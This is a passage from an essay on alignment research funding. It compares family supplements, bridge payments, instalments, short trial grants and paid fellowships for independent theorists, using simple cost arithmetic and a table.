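times as much as the person they replace. If all the parents are newcomers, n is 30% and q is 1.25. If two-thirds of them would have come anyway, n is 10% and each newcomer has to contribute 75% more. That could still happen in a field where one good idea may be worth several ordinary years of work, but a funder shouldn't assume it. It could waste less by letting applicants say what they need, as AIM does with its staff.

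The supplement might also keep parents in the field for longer. Suppose a theorist's first year is worth half a normal year, and the supplement raises the share of parents who continue each year from 60% to 80%. Their average stay doubles, from 2.5 years to 5. But the cost of a normal year's worth of work rises from $125,000 to about $139,000, because each parent costs more every year. Longer stays would offset the cost of the supplement only if theorists kept improving well after their first year.

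### Covering the gap

Many parents could live on a grant while it lasted but couldn't get through the months after it. The parent in the earlier example has enough money for about three months after a year on $100,000, assuming no state income tax. A $25,000 supplement would extend that to between five and six months.

A funder could get almost the same result by promising $25,000 only to parents whose renewal it refuses. If 30% of grantees are parents and one in five of them fails to get a renewal, the promise costs

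0.3 × 0.2 × $25,000 = $1,500

per grantee on average, a fifth of the cost of the supplement. It wouldn't help a family that runs short every month during the grant. For a family whose main fear is the gap, it is much better value.

A bridge payment to someone waiting for a decision is cheaper still. If the theorist keeps working for those three months, the funder gets a quarter of a person-year for its $25,000, the same rate as any other grant. No alignment funder seems to promise either kind of payment as a standard term, though the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's gradual reductions in funding serve a similar purpose for biologists.

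The simplest remedy is for funders to decide on renewals earlier. If a funder decides in month nine of a 12-month grant, a theorist it turns down has three paid months to look for something else, and the funder spends nothing extra on stipends. But the funder has to judge nine months of work instead of twelve. Giving the same notice on a six-month grant would leave only three months of work to judge, so early decisions work best with longer grants.

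They also take staff time, which has been fairly cheap. Linch and calebp (Caleb Parikh) reported in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, a 2023 appeal for donations, that EA Funds had paid out $35 million in a year and spent about $700,000 on running costs. Doubling those running costs to get faster answers would have taken another 2% of the amount paid out, less than a third of the cost of the family supplement. Running costs were low partly because some grantmakers worked for free, so real improvements might cost more.

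Three months' notice is enough for a programmer to find another job, but not for a mathematician who wants to return to academia, where departments hire once a year. The mathematician needs a rolling grant. A funder could start with two years of money and decide at the end of each year whether to add another, so that a theorist it dropped would always have a full year left. The funder would then pay $100,000 for the last year of someone it no longer wanted to support, though it would still get a year of work.

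### Fourteen researchers or ten

The same appeal started an argument about whether a funder should shorten its grants when money is tight. The LTFF had many strong applications and little cash, and expected more donations at the end of the year. Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful to the fund as $140 would be three months later.

A donor found this hard to believe, because most of the grants on the fund's list paid people for six to twelve months, so the fund could pay half of each grant immediately and hold another funding round when the money arrived.

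A fund manager replied that living on a 12-month grant was "already quite rough". With three-month grants, the fund would lose some people to universities and companies, and many of the rest would spend much of their time looking for jobs. Project leaders would struggle to hire anyone for three months, and the manager wasn't sure it was possible to fund a doctoral student for part of a semester.

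The donor agreed that paying in advance was better for the researchers, but would still much rather fund 14 people in instalments than 10 of similar quality in advance. If the fund really was that short of money, 40% more researchers was a lot to give up. The manager then pointed out that nobody had promised the extra donations, so the fund couldn't plan around them.

Suppose a theorist spends one month of each grant job-hunting and reapplying. Fourteen people on three-month grants work two months in every three, so over a year they do 14 × 2/3 ≈ 9.3 years of research. Ten people on 12-month grants do 10 × 11/12 ≈ 9.2, so funding 40% more people on short grants adds almost no research. If two of the fourteen leave for safer jobs and nobody replaces them, the other twelve do 8 years of research, over a year less than the ten on longer grants.

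Instalments don't have to cause this problem. Most employees get paid monthly, and they don't look for a new job every month, because they expect the next payment. The EU also pays for its fellowships in instalments. According to UKRO, it pays at most 75% in advance and holds back 10% until it has accepted the final report. The university has an employment contract with the fellow, so the university, not the fellow, has to cope with the delay.

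An alignment funder could do the same by promising twelve months of funding and paying it out every three months. It would need to be sure it had the money, and Linch and calebp said they could borrow against a large donor's firm promise or make conditional grants. Borrowing is better, because a theorist can't pay rent with a conditional grant. Nobody tested any of this. Two weeks after the appeal, the LTFF had raised about $3.3 million, including matching funds, and the shortage had eased.

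### The case for short trials

Multi-year grants spare researchers the risk of repeated renewals, but they take away a funder's chance to stop paying, which matters a great deal when most first grants fail. Adam Gleave, then one of the LTFF's managers, said in its 2020 question session that the fund was willing to back projects that would probably fail, and so set a higher bar for renewals than for first grants. He thought most employers were right to be more cautious, because firing people harms morale. A period of funded independent work gives a risky candidate work to show those employers.

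Suppose a funder supports ten beginners, only two of whom will turn out to produce useful work. Three-year grants for all ten cost $3 million and yield six years of useful work, or $500,000 for each useful year. If the funder instead gives everyone one year and then funds only those two for two more, it spends $1.4 million for the same six years.

Short trials may put off strong people who have families or good jobs, and the funder may still not be able to tell who is strong after a year. In the table, a funder with poor judgement renews 60% of the strong researchers and 20% of the others.

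| Terms | Strong researchers among the ten | Funder's judgement after a year | Cost of a year of strong work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years for everyone | 2 | Not needed | $500,000 |
| One-year trial, then two more years | 2 | Perfect | $233,000 |
| One-year trial, then two more years | 1 | Perfect | $400,000 |
| One-year trial, then two more years | 2 | Poor | $355,000 |
| One-year trial, then two more years | 1 | Poor | $673,000 |

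A short trial grant is still the better choice if it drives away half the strong people or if the funder judges badly, but not if both happen. Both could happen in theoretical work, because a good theorist may have little to show after a year and strong mathematicians have other careers to protect. The case for a short first grant is still strong for beginners in general, but it is much weaker for someone whose work the funder has already followed for two years.

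Gleave's other objection to long grants was that he thought it was hard to do great work alone. Before funding someone to work independently for years, he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit them. He saw the LTFF's money partly as a way to support people until an organisation hired them. Some of his colleagues worried more about bad incentives inside organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent researchers. A commenter pointed out that the founders of the first alignment organisations had managed without alignment mentors.

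In 2020 Gleave estimated that organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year while mentoring new staff properly. His median guess was that their growth would overtake the supply of new people in three to seven years. Six years later, EA Funds argued that the field was short of organisations, so independents may be waiting longer for jobs than he expected.

### Paid ways in

Several programmes now offer paid entry periods, which help people who can't afford the unpaid months before a first grant. Multi-year grants and bridge payments don't help this group.

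AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026) advertised a fellowship, run with the AI Alignment Foundation, that paid $12,000 for eight weeks of full-time alignment research. It was open to people at any career stage, including the self-taught, and was entirely remote. Richard Möhn, who didn't want to leave Kagoshima, could have done it from home. But it had only six places, and someone with a job would have needed eight weeks of leave.

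An entry period costs a funder little compared with a grant. Ten stipends of $12,000 cost as much as 1.2 person-years of ordinary grants, not counting staff and computing. That is a bargain if one of the ten recipients goes on to do good theory for several years and wouldn't have started otherwise.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests a cheaper first step for mid-career people. It describes Praxis, a two-day event of talks about AI safety, whose organisers used competition results to identify and invite some of the best debaters of the past decade. Attendees who wanted to change careers could then apply for a transition grant from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, or from Coefficient Giving. The post raises the question of whether the same could work for mathematicians.

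Inviting people directly might work better for mathematicians than for most people, because organisers could find strong candidates from their published theorems and invite a 45-year-old as easily as a 25-year-old. Invitations would also reach people who have never heard of alignment grants. But a mathematician with a family would still need a long enough grant to live on afterwards.

### Where the new money is going

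All these trade-offs depend on money for individuals being scarce, which may not last. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that people who got rich from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give away. One-thousandth of the lower figure, $37 million, is more than the LTFF gave out in nine years and would pay for about 340 theorists for a year, even with the family supplement.

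So far, the plans for this money mostly concern organisations. Ransohoff expects the shortage to shift from money to good places to spend it. At the Transformative AI Fund, individuals compete with new organisations for seed money that would support about ten people for a year. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

AI companies pay some outside individuals directly. OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for external safety researchers that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. At under five months, it is another short grant, and it comes from a company whose systems the fellows may want to criticise.

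Nobody has published a breakdown of how much of the new wealth reaches individuals, but they appear to be getting fellowships and small grants, while donors are preparing to give the largest sums to organisations. That could help parents, who may prefer a salary and parental leave to a bigger stipend, as long as some of the new organisations hire theorists and let them choose their own problems.

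Asked in 2020 how to spend $1 billion, one LTFF manager suggested giving at least $10 million each to the twenty people who seemed to be doing the best work on the long-term future, so that they could build support around themselves. This would remove funding worries for twenty people with established reputations, but it wouldn't help an unknown postdoc.

Someone also has to recognise good theory before it is famous. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh doubted that evaluators' time was the main limit on spending billions well. He argued that grantmakers rarely know an area deeply without years of experience in it, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that others overlook. Full-time staff can give an applicant with children a quicker answer, but they may be less likely to fund unfamiliar mathematics.
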